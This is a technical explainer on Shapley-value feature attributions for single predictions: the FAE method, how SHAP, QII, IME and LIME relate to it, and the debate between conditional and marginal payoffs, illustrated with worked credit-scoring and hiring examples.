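# Formulate, approximate, explain: contrastive Shapley explanations of single predictions and their relation to LIME and SHAP

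## What it means to divide one prediction among its inputs

Formulate, approximate, explain (FAE) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by comparing it with the model's predictions for other, deliberately chosen inputs. It is one of a family of methods that apply the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group of people earn together, to the pieces of information that go into a prediction. Merrick and Taly (2019) introduced FAE in a preprint, *The Explanation Game*, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in Dublin in August 2020 (Merrick and Taly, 2020). Both worked at Fiddler Labs, a San Francisco startup that, according to Martin in *AI Explains AI*, sells a platform businesses use to explain, monitor and analyse their AI products.

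### Explaining one prediction

A model here is a function that turns a list of input values into a number. A bank's credit model might take input variables, called features, such as an applicant's income, debts and recent borrowing, and return a probability of default. A local explanation accounts for one output of the model, such as one applicant's score, whereas a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs.

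An analyst can divide a small linear model's prediction among its inputs by multiplying each feature by its coefficient. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees, the models now in common use, perform too many operations for anyone to find a feature's role by looking at the parameters.

Developers want local explanations because a model can score well for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of the held-out examples correctly. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. They also describe a medical dataset in which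 the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. This fault is hard to spot in the raw data, but an explanation that lists "patient ID" among the reasons makes it obvious.

Lenders also have legal reasons to explain their decisions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, trace part of the demand for explanations to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whose adverse action notices tell people why a lender refused them, and to the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection regulation. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and offer a way to correct errors. A list of the data does not show which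 items counted against the applicant or by how much. This matters because the Federal Reserve has warned, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A bank that wants to know whether rent history drove a particular refusal needs a figure for how much rent history contributed to it.

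Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) add the supervisor's perspective in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. They point out that bias can go undetected in a model whose outputs nobody can explain, and that a supervisor is unlikely to trust such outputs. They also acknowledge that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. This is one reason researchers in this field rely so much on mathematical axioms and so little on experiment.

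### Attributions that add up

The local explanations discussed here are lists of numbers called attributions. Each attribution is the share of a prediction, or of a difference between predictions, that the explanation assigns to a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) separates this task from explanation in general. The statement "Your mortgage would have been approved with 15 percent less debt" explains a refusal but assigns no feature a share of it. Other methods credit individual training examples or the internal parts of a network, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses them alongside feature attribution.

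Attributions are additive when they sum to the prediction minus a starting value. For a model f, an input x and m features, the requirement reads

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

where φ₁ to φₘ are the attributions and φ₀ is the starting value, usually the model's average output or its output for some standard input. If the average applicant has a default risk of 10 percent and this one has 28, the attributions have 18 points to share out. The first 10 belong to no feature.

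The choice of starting value can change the attributions substantially. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, where the analyst computes attributions by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. This implicitly compares every feature with zero. If the data code men as 0, the attribution to gender for a male subject is 0, and being male seems to have no effect. If an equivalent model codes men as 1 and gives the same prediction for the same man, the attribution becomes −10 because zero no longer means male.

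Once the comparison is fixed, it is clear how to split the total for a linear model, but not always for other models. Suppose the predicted risk jumps only when an applicant has both a low income and many new accounts. We could attribute the whole jump to either feature, or divide it between them in any proportion, and still meet the requirement that the numbers add up.

### The Shapley value

Game theorists met the same problem among people. Lloyd Shapley published his solution in 1953, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restates it in a form that is easy to compute. Let v(S) be what a group S of players can earn on its own. Line the players up in a random order, with every order equally likely, and let them join one at a time. Each player brings a gain at the moment of joining, and the Shapley value of player i is the average of that gain:

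φᵢ = E[ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

Here Pᵢ is the set of players who joined before i, and E is the average over all orders.

One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves. Anna and Ben each own a right glove, and Carla owns a left one. A pair sells for one dollar, and an unpaired glove is worth nothing. The three can join in six different orders.

| Order of joining | Anna's gain | Ben's gain | Carla's gain |
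|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anna, Carla, Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben, Anna, Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben, Carla, Anna | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carla, Anna, Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla, Ben, Anna | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 |

Carla completes a pair in four of the six orders, so she gets about 67 cents. Anna and Ben, who own the right gloves, get about 17 cents each under Shapley's rule because either can supply the right glove if the other is absent. A competitive market would drive the price of right gloves to zero, because there is one too many.

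This rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Under the dummy axiom, a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing, as would a fourth trader who arrived without a glove. Under symmetry, two players who always add the same amount receive the same share, as Anna and Ben do. Under efficiency, the shares sum to what the whole group earns, which here is one dollar. Under linearity, if the payoffs of one game are a weighted sum of the payoffs of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

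These axioms are attractive for attributions. Efficiency makes the attributions add up as required, and the dummy axiom seems to ensure that a feature the model ignores gets zero. But the computation grows quickly with the number of players. Three players have six joining orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so programs for larger games usually average over a random sample of orders or use some other approximation. A more serious problem is that the axioms take v as given, so they can divide a game's payoffs correctly even if it was the wrong game to choose.

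### A model cannot leave a feature out

In the glove market, v for Anna and Carla without Ben is what the two get by selling a pair while Ben stays at home. A credit model with three inputs can't leave one out in this way, because it needs all three to return a prediction, so "the prediction without income" has to be defined. Chen and colleagues write that machine learning models "are not coalitional games by default". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values.

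One way to handle an absent feature is to train a separate model for every subset of the features, as in an older method that Lundberg and Lee describe. This requires 32 models for five features and over a million for twenty. The resulting explanation would also describe all of these models, though only one of them scored the applicant. The usual approach is to keep that one model and substitute another value for the absent feature.

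Suppose a credit model uses three features: yearly income, accounts opened in the last two years, and the ratio of debt to income. It predicts a 28 percent risk of default for an applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars, six new accounts and a debt ratio of 35 percent. The analyst picks a second applicant as the reference (also called the baseline or background point). This applicant earns 70,000 dollars, has one new account and a debt ratio of 20 percent, and has a predicted risk of 4 percent. To make a feature "absent", the analyst replaces the first applicant's value with the reference's. This creates a composite input, an artificial applicant with some values from the first applicant and the rest from the reference. Three features allow eight combinations, including the two original applicants.

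| Values from the applicant | Income | New accounts | Debt ratio | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (the reference) | 70,000 | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| income | 40,000 | 1 | 20% | 7% |
| accounts | 70,000 | 6 | 20% | 10% |
| debt ratio | 70,000 | 1 | 35% | 7% |
| income, accounts | 40,000 | 6 | 20% | 19% |
| income, debt ratio | 40,000 | 1 | 35% | 10% |
| accounts, debt ratio | 70,000 | 6 | 35% | 13% |
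| all (the applicant) | 40,000 | 6 | 35% | 28% |

In what Merrick and Taly call a single-reference game, each combination's payoff is its predicted risk minus the reference's 4 percent. The features join one at a time, as the glove owners did. The new accounts add 6 points in the two orders where they join first, 12 when they come second after income, 6 when they come second after the debt ratio, and 18 in the two orders where they come last. Their average contribution over the six orders is 11 points. The same calculation gives 8 points to income and 5 to the debt ratio. The three contributions add up to 24 points, the difference between 4 and 28 percent.

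The division depends on the reference. We can instead compare the applicant with someone who also earns 40,000 dollars but has one new account and a 20 percent debt ratio, and whose risk is 7 percent (second row of the table). Income now receives exactly zero, because replacing 40,000 with 40,000 changes nothing, while the accounts receive 15 points and the debt ratio 6. Both sets of numbers are right, since the first compares the applicant with a better-paid borrower who has few debts and the second with a borrower on the same pay.

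Some researchers have looked for a neutral reference, such as an all-black image for an image classifier. Tables of personal data seldom offer one, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also observes. To a lender, for example, an income of zero is not neutral. The average applicant is not much better as a reference because, as Chen and colleagues remark, averaging a gender variable gives a half-male, half-female person who does not appear in any dataset.

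The common alternative is to draw the absent features' values from a reference distribution, which is a weighted group of references. If the two borrowers above form such a group with equal weights, the starting value is the mean of 4 and 7, or 5.5 percent. By linearity, each attribution is the mean of its two earlier values, which gives 4 points for income, 13 for the accounts and 5.5 for the debt ratio. Merrick and Taly prove that this averaging holds for any reference distribution when the analyst fills in absent features without regard to the present ones.

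These numbers measure how the output changes when someone edits the model's input. They don't predict what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed, since a real pay rise might change her debt ratio along with her income. Sarpong and Commey list confusing the two among the main sources of misreading where the stakes are high. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce a sample insurance notice with a simpler defect. It lists driving history as having a 40 percent impact on the customer's premium, vehicle type 30 percent and location 20 percent, but doesn't identify the drivers or the premium used for comparison.

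### LIME, SHAP and FAE

The payoff function assigns a value to a set of present features when the others are absent. Shapley methods that all satisfy the four axioms can still disagree because they use different payoff functions. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs for altered inputs close to the original. SHAP is the family of Shapley-value explanations that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, together with several ways of estimating them.

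Merrick and Taly object that existing Shapley methods treat the reference distribution as a technical detail of the software. They want the person who needs the explanation to choose it, an idea they take from psychologists' work on how people explain surprising events. In the formulate step, that person asks a contrastive question, of the form "why this outcome and not that one?", which determines what belongs in the reference distribution. In the approximate step, the analyst draws references from that distribution and estimates the Shapley values of the single-reference game for each one. In the explain step, the analyst summarises the resulting attributions, for example by averaging them, and reports the uncertainty due to sampling.

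## A two-feature hiring rule on which exact Shapley methods disagree

Shapley methods can disagree even on a model small enough for their values to be computed exactly. Merrick and Taly show this with an example they adapted from the paper that introduced Quantitative Input Influence (QII), one of the four methods they compare. In the example, a moving company uses a model to decide whom to hire. The model takes two features coded 0 or 1, whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter, and returns 1 for "hire" or 0 for "don't hire".

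The software might follow one of two rules. The first, f_male, hires every man and no women, regardless of how well they can lift. The second, f_both, hires only men who are good lifters.

| Male | Good lifter | Share of applicants | f_male | f_both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

No woman in this pool is a good lifter, and much of the disagreement comes from that empty row.

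The prediction to explain is the one for a man who lifts well, whom both rules hire. The four methods differ only in where they get values for an absent feature. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it, takes them from applicants who share the present features' values, which is a conditional payoff. KernelSHAP takes them from the whole pool, regardless of the present values, which is a marginal payoff. QII also ignores the present values, and it draws each absent feature separately, so that any link between two absent features disappears too. IME, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) introduced in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, gives every possible input the same weight. (Merrick and Taly remark that the IME papers leave some doubt about this, and they assume equal weights.)

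| Method | f_male: male | f_male: lifting | f_both: male | f_both: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (original definition) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| QII | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Merrick and Taly identify two problems here. Under f_male, SHAP gives lifting half the credit, although the rule doesn't use it. Anyone checking the software for sex discrimination would conclude that it weighs sex and lifting equally. Under f_both, the rule treats its two features alike and the applicant has a 1 on both, yet only IME gives the features equal shares.

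### How lifting gets credit from a rule that ignores it

The SHAP figures for f_male take a few lines to work out by hand. Lundberg and Lee define the payoff of a set of present features as the output we should expect from the model if we know those features and nothing else. If we know nothing about an applicant, we should expect 0.9, since nine in ten are men. Payoffs count from there:

- If we know that the applicant is male, we expect 1, so the payoff is 0.1.
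- If we know only that the applicant is a good lifter, we also expect 1, because every good lifter in the pool is a man. The payoff is again 0.1.
- If we know both, we still expect 1, and the payoff is still 0.1.

Whichever feature joins first therefore gains 0.1, and the other gains nothing. There are two orders, so each feature averages 0.05.

This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because in this game lifting adds 0.1 when it joins first. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) distinguish the model from the payoff function, which is built from the model and the data. The axioms hold for the payoff function, but people who cite them usually want guarantees about the model.

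KernelSHAP avoids the problem because of a simplifying assumption. Lundberg and Lee meant it to estimate the conditional values, but conditional expectations are hard to compute, so they assumed that the features are independent. That assumption is false in the hiring pool, where KernelSHAP gives 0.10 and 0.

### One game with different references

KernelSHAP, QII and IME turn out to be the same method with different reference distributions. Write z(x, r, S) for the composite of the explained input x and a reference r in which the features in S come from x. The payoff of the single-reference game is then

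v_{x,r}(S) = f(z(x, r, S)) − f(r)

Merrick and Taly's general game replaces the one reference with a random reference R from a distribution D, and averages:

v_{x,D}(S) = E[ f(z(x, R, S)) ] − E[ f(R) ]

This is KernelSHAP's game if D is the applicant pool. It is QII's game if D is an artificial pool with the same shares of men and good lifters but no link between the two, and IME's if D gives all inputs equal weight.

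Their Proposition 1 is the averaging rule that combined the two borrowers in the credit example:

φᵢ(v_{x,D}) = E[ φᵢ(v_{x,R}) ]

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so v_{x,D}(S) = E[ v_{x,R}(S) ] for every set S. The general game is thus a sum of single-reference games, each weighted by the weight D gives its reference. By the linearity axiom, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of the single-reference games' Shapley values.

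Proposition 2 states that a feature the model does not use gets zero attribution, whatever the distribution D. For any reference r and any set S without feature i, the composites z(x, r, S) and z(x, r, S ∪ {i}) differ at most in feature i. If the model does not use that feature, its output is the same for both, so adding i to S changes nothing. This holds for every S, so the Shapley value of i is zero in every single-reference game. By Proposition 1, the attribution of i against D is the average of these values, so it is also zero.

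Neither argument works for SHAP's original definition, because its pool of references changes as we add features. Once we know that the applicant lifts well, the pool no longer includes women, and the expected output rises from 0.9 to 1 even though f_male does not use lifting ability. No single distribution D can reproduce this, so Merrick and Taly leave conditional payoffs out of their framework.

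### Four comparisons, three sets of weights

Proposition 1 makes the rest of the table easy to check. There are only four possible references. For f_both, if the reference is a woman who can't lift, neither of the man's features is enough alone, so whichever is added second gets all the credit, and each averages 0.5. If the reference is a woman who lifts well, only sex differs, so it gets all the credit. If the reference is a man who can't lift, lifting gets all the credit. If the reference is another man who lifts well, there is no difference to explain.

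| Reference | Male | Lifting | KernelSHAP's weight | QII's weight | IME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Woman, good lifter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Man, not a good lifter | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Man, good lifter | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

QII's weights come from multiplication. Men make up 90 percent of the pool and good lifters 50 percent, so women who lift well get a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, though the pool contains none. The attributions follow:

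- KernelSHAP: male 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and lifting 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.45.
- QII: male 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.075, and lifting 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.475.
- IME: male 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, and lifting the same.

The totals also differ, at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.75, because each distribution has a different average output as its baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point with a rule that multiplies two features that always agree. Treating the features as independent lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0.25.

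Of the three methods, only IME gives the two features equal shares for f_both, because only its distribution treats them alike. Sundararajan and Najmi count this dependence on the distribution as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) disagree in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue that a value far from its average contributes more to an unusual output than a value close to it, and that a feature exactly at its average contributes nothing, even if the model treats all its features identically. In the hiring pool, nine in ten applicants are men but only half are good lifters, so being male does less to set this man apart than lifting well does.

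### Comparing him with the rejected applicants

Merrick and Taly do not apply their framework to the hiring rule, but we can do so with the four comparisons alone. Suppose someone asks why the company hired this man and not the applicants it rejected. Under f_both, the rejected applicants are the women (10 percent of the pool) and the men who can't lift (40 percent), so the two groups have weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Being male gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and lifting gets 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. Under f_male, the company rejects only the women, none of whom lifts well, so being male gets 1 and lifting gets 0.

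The result for f_male is what an auditor would hope for. The result for f_both is awkward for Merrick and Taly, who hold unequal shares against the older methods on the ground that the rule is symmetric. With KernelSHAP the two shares are 0.4 apart, and with a deliberately chosen contrast they are 0.8 apart. (The ratio stays at one to nine, because the only references we removed were men identical to the one being explained, who contributed zero.)

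The complaint about symmetry is the weaker part of their case. Four out of five rejected applicants were men who differed from the hired man only in that they couldn't lift. Lifting should therefore get most of the credit when he is compared with the rejected applicants, though sex would get all of it if he were compared with a woman who lifts as well as he does. But this also means that the 0.1 for sex does not measure how much the rule discriminates. The rule f_both would reject every woman who applied, so an auditor who was reassured by the low figure would be badly wrong.

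### Should an unused feature get credit?

Their other complaint, about credit for unused features, belongs to a larger dispute over conditional and marginal payoffs. Many papers call these observational and interventional, or on-manifold and off-manifold. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the two sides in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The dispute is still open and confusing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice "a source of controversy" and cites well-known advocates of each side as supporters of the other.

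Janzing and colleagues give the main argument for marginal payoffs. They separate an applicant's real attributes from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. These inputs cause the program's output, so we can find their effects without knowing how sex, strength and the other real attributes affect one another, which may be hard to establish. To find the effect of one input, we set it to a value and draw the others from their ordinary distribution, without conditioning on the value we set. This gives the marginal payoff. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut computes the right quantity, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

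Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection. Calculating a conditional payoff requires other people who share the applicant's values, and there may be none when features are continuous. If nobody else in the data has this applicant's exact income or exact age, whichever feature joins first narrows the data to the applicant alone and receives the whole difference. Every feature therefore ends up with the same attribution, whatever the model does. They tested conditional attributions on data from 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model that used only three of the ten features, and the other seven also received credit. Treating similar values as equal reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as similar.

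Chen, Janizek and colleagues tried to measure which kind of attribution would help a borrower more. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by attribution. Then they set the features to their averages one at a time, up to ten of them, starting from the top of the list. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test could hardly have come out otherwise, though. For a linear model like theirs, with coefficients β and feature averages μ, the marginal attribution is

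φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

which is precisely how much the model's score (here the log odds of default) changes when someone sets feature i to its average. The experiment shows that marginal attributions describe the model's response to edited inputs. It doesn't show that real borrowers could make those edits.

### Rules that agree on every real applicant

One argument for conditional payoffs comes from comparing f_both with a third rule, f_lift, which hires every good lifter of either sex. The two rules differ only on women who lift well, and the company's pool has none, so both rules hire the same people from it. SHAP's original definition gives both rules the same attributions, 0.028 for being male and 0.472 for lifting. KernelSHAP gives 0.05 and 0.45 for f_both but 0 and 0.50 for f_lift.

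KernelSHAP can distinguish the rules because it evaluates them on an applicant who isn't in the pool. When it compares the hired man with a woman who can't lift, one of the composites combines her sex with his ability to lift. The rule f_both rejects this imaginary woman, while f_lift hires her.

The two sides disagree about whether that difference belongs in an explanation. If a manager wrote the rule, the difference clearly belongs there, because the first strong woman to apply will be hired under one rule and turned away under the other. If a neural network learned the rule from past applicants, its output for strong women is a guess that no training example corrected. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generalise the point in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Whenever features depend on each other, many formulas give identical outputs on all realistic data, yet their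 marginal attributions can differ.

A strong woman is possible, but some composites are not. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) notes that in census data a composite can describe a husband who has never married. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. If only the third feature is replaced, it almost always stops equaling that product, and the resulting input is unlike any the model was trained on.

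Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested how much harm this does. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features that normally rise and fall together. In one percent of the points, the outliers, the first five features moved in the opposite direction to the rest. A standard outlier detector identified all the outliers, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to those five features. Marginal attributions failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise and in two thirds when it had the most, because mixing ordinary points had created composites that also looked like outliers. Conditional attributions made far fewer errors, but the researchers had designed the data and could draw from the true conditional distributions, which nobody has for real applicants.

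### Exposing a stand-in for a protected trait

Conditional payoffs can also show when a model has stopped using sex but relies on features that reveal it, an advantage that matters more for discrimination. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5 percent of people, yet its marginal attribution to sex, averaged over the data, was zero, while the conditional attributions barely changed. Kumar and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this, in which researchers built models that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on the composites that KernelSHAP creates.

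The same property makes conditional attributions hard to interpret. Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data from 25,535 people, without using body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit because it is correlated with waist size and other features in the model. They suggest that an auditor could use this to find hidden reliance on an excluded trait, but concede that a simple check of correlations would also find it.

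But credit for a trait doesn't prove that the model relies on it, even indirectly. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) examined classifiers that used only race. Conditional attributions gave similar importance to unrelated columns that correlated with race. The hiring example has the same defect in both directions. SHAP attributes half of f_male's reliance on sex to lifting, and it gives sex 0.028 under f_lift, which treats men and women identically.

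Conditional attributions also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the attributions of all the others. Suppose the moving company adds a column for the title "Mr", which duplicates the column for sex. Under f_male, each of the three features is worth 0.1 if it joins first and nothing otherwise, so each gets 0.033. The attribution to the "male" column has fallen by a third, though the rule and the applicants are the same. Adding more copies would lower it further, so a company could use them to make sex look unimportant.

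Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two payoffs a catch-22. Chen, Janizek and colleagues think it depends on the purpose, and give an example where the model itself is of little interest. They used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Then they fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional attributions spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal attributions did, which is useful to a biologist deciding what to test next. But marginal attributions did about as well with a regression that itself spreads weight across correlated genes. That regression took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

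*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also matches the type of attribution to its purpose, with marginal attributions for a court and conditional ones for a hospital. It proposes splitting a conditional attribution into two parts, the feature's direct effect on the model and the information it carries about other features. Under f_male, all of lifting's 0.05 would fall in the second part, and showing this would remove the most misleading thing about SHAP's answer.

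Frye, Rowat and Feige drop the symmetry axiom and count only the joining orders in which known causes come before their effects. In a census model, they let age, sex, race and native country join before marital status, occupation and the rest. Sex had a small attribution when all orders counted equally, but the largest of any feature when it joined before the features it influences. To test for unfair discrimination, they reverse the order. In university admissions, for example, the applicant's choice of department may be a legitimate influence, so it joins before sex, and sex gets credit only for what department can't account for. The attributions therefore depend on which influences someone judges legitimate.

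### Keeping composites realistic

The marginal side has the better argument when a person wants to know why a model refused her, because the model made the decision. The composites remain a problem, and most recent work tries to make them more realistic. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, developed early ways to estimate conditional payoffs, and the software package *shapr*, described by Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), offers many more. Some methods draw the absent values from an estimate of their distribution given the present ones. Others skip the composites and train a regression to predict the model's output from the present features alone. Both approaches make the explanation depend on a second model, whose errors become part of the attributions.

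Few people use such tools. According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all other packages compute only marginal values. Even TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees which once seemed an exception, often estimates conditional values with severe bias. When Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues compared its values with both kinds, they roughly matched the marginal ones. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "we used SHAP" which payoff function produced the numbers.

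Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise, ManifoldShap, which keeps the marginal payoff but restricts it to composites that look realistic to a separate classifier, trained to recognise inputs unlike the data. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, replace the classifier with rules from the database the data came from. In their example, a lender has refused a 35-year-old applicant, and the table records both age and a life stage of "young", "middle" or "older". KernelSHAP combines the applicant's age with the life stage of a 63-year-old and evaluates the model on a 35-year-old who is "older". It then reports life stage as the main reason for the prediction, with an attribution of 0.23. RelShap finds in the data that each age belongs to exactly one life stage, and fills in "middle" whenever the age is 35. The attribution to life stage drops to zero, and age becomes the main reason.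 Lee and colleagues computed both sets of numbers exactly, so sampling error can't explain the difference. They caution that the attribution to life stage would not always drop to zero.

A rule that ties life stage to age excludes only people who cannot exist, which makes it safer than a classifier trained on past applicants. A classifier trained on the moving company's pool might well reject a strong woman as unrealistic, because the pool has none. f_both and f_lift differ only in their output for strong women, so a method that excludes them cannot determine which of the two the company uses.

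With FAE, the choice of references gives some control over whether the model is run on unfamiliar kinds of input. If we compare the hired man only with men who can't lift, every composite is a man of a kind already in the pool. But this comparison can't measure the effect of sex. To measure that, we have to run the model on a woman who lifts well and then decide whether to believe its output.

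## LIME on the same hiring rule

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also runs the model on altered inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it on the assumption that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input.

### The algorithm

LIME explains a prediction in five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each of which keeps some features and changes or removes the rest.
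2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that uses only a few features and predicts the output from which features a copy kept.
5. Read off the coefficients.

For a text classifier, altering the input means deleting words, and for an image it means greying out patches. Formally, the explanation of input x is the simple model g that solves

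ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

Here f is the model to explain and G is the set of simple models allowed. Each altered copy z has a list z′ of ones and zeros that records which features it kept. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to forbid more than K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they choose K features with Lasso regression and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

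With 5,000 altered copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a model may be too irregular for a linear model to fit well, even close to the input, and suggest telling the user how good the fit is.

### The hired man again

Merrick and Taly did not include LIME in their hiring table, so this calculation is not theirs. It applies LIME to f_both, which hires only men who lift well, to explain why one such man is hired. His input is (1, 1), and an absent feature is set to 0, so there are four possible copies. Suppose each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by w, which is between 0 and 1. The original then has weight 1, the two copies with one change each have weight w, and the copy with two changes has weight w².

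Among the men, the rule returns 1 for the good lifter (weight 1) and 0 for the other (weight w), so the weighted average is 1/(1+w). Among the women it always returns 0. Good lifters outweigh the others by the same ratio in both groups, so the coefficient for being male is just the difference between the two averages:

β(male) = β(lifting) = 1 / (1 + w)

The coefficient for lifting is the same by symmetry. The general formula for LIME's coefficients derived in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the same answer here if each feature has two possible values.

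If all four copies count equally (w = 1), each coefficient is 0.5. As the neighbourhood shrinks and w approaches 0, both coefficients approach 1, so their sum approaches 2, although the rule's output is never more than 1. This is reasonable for a description of the rule's behaviour near the input, because this man would not get the job if either feature alone changed.

The equal-weight fit also has an intercept of −0.25, so it predicts −0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 for the hired man, while the rule outputs 1. LIME does not require the fitted model to match the rule's output on the input being explained.

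LIME correctly explains f_male, the rule that hires every man. The rule is linear, so LIME fits it perfectly, with coefficients of 1 for being male and 0 for lifting, whatever w is. Garreau and von Luxburg prove more generally that, under LIME's standard treatment of tables, a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

### How local the default settings are

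Most users never choose w. According to the LIME documentation, the software by default divides each numerical feature into quartiles, makes 5,000 altered copies, reports at most ten features, and sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

Garreau and von Luxburg describe what happens next. For each copy and each feature, the software picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from within it. The linear model sees only whether the copy is in the same bin as the original. The explanation therefore refers to a range, such as "income between 35,000 and 50,000", and not to income as such. If k features have moved to another bin, the copy's weight is

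π = exp( −k / (2ν²) )

where ν is the kernel width. With the documented width, a copy that has left the original's bin on every single feature still has 41 percent of the original's weight, however many columns there are. (Garreau and von Luxburg give a slightly wider default, which would make it 51 percent.) The average copy has changed three quarters of its bins. By default, then, LIME's neighbourhood covers most of the range of the data.

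Garreau and von Luxburg show that, because LIME bins the features, its explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into, apart from sampling noise. Two loan applicants who share a quartile on every feature get the same coefficients, even if the model accepts one and refuses the other. An applicant just across a bin boundary may get completely different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg also find that certain kernel widths can make a coefficient zero, and that explanations of decision trees can contain misleading artefacts.

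For categorical features, such as sex in the hiring pool, the software draws values from the training data, one column at a time, because categories have no quartiles. Nine in ten copies of the hired man will therefore be men, and half will be good lifters. The default width for two columns makes w about 0.64, and the coefficients for f_both are 0.61 for being male and 0.93 for lifting. Lifting has the larger coefficient because it makes a difference only among men, who carry 93 percent of the total weight.

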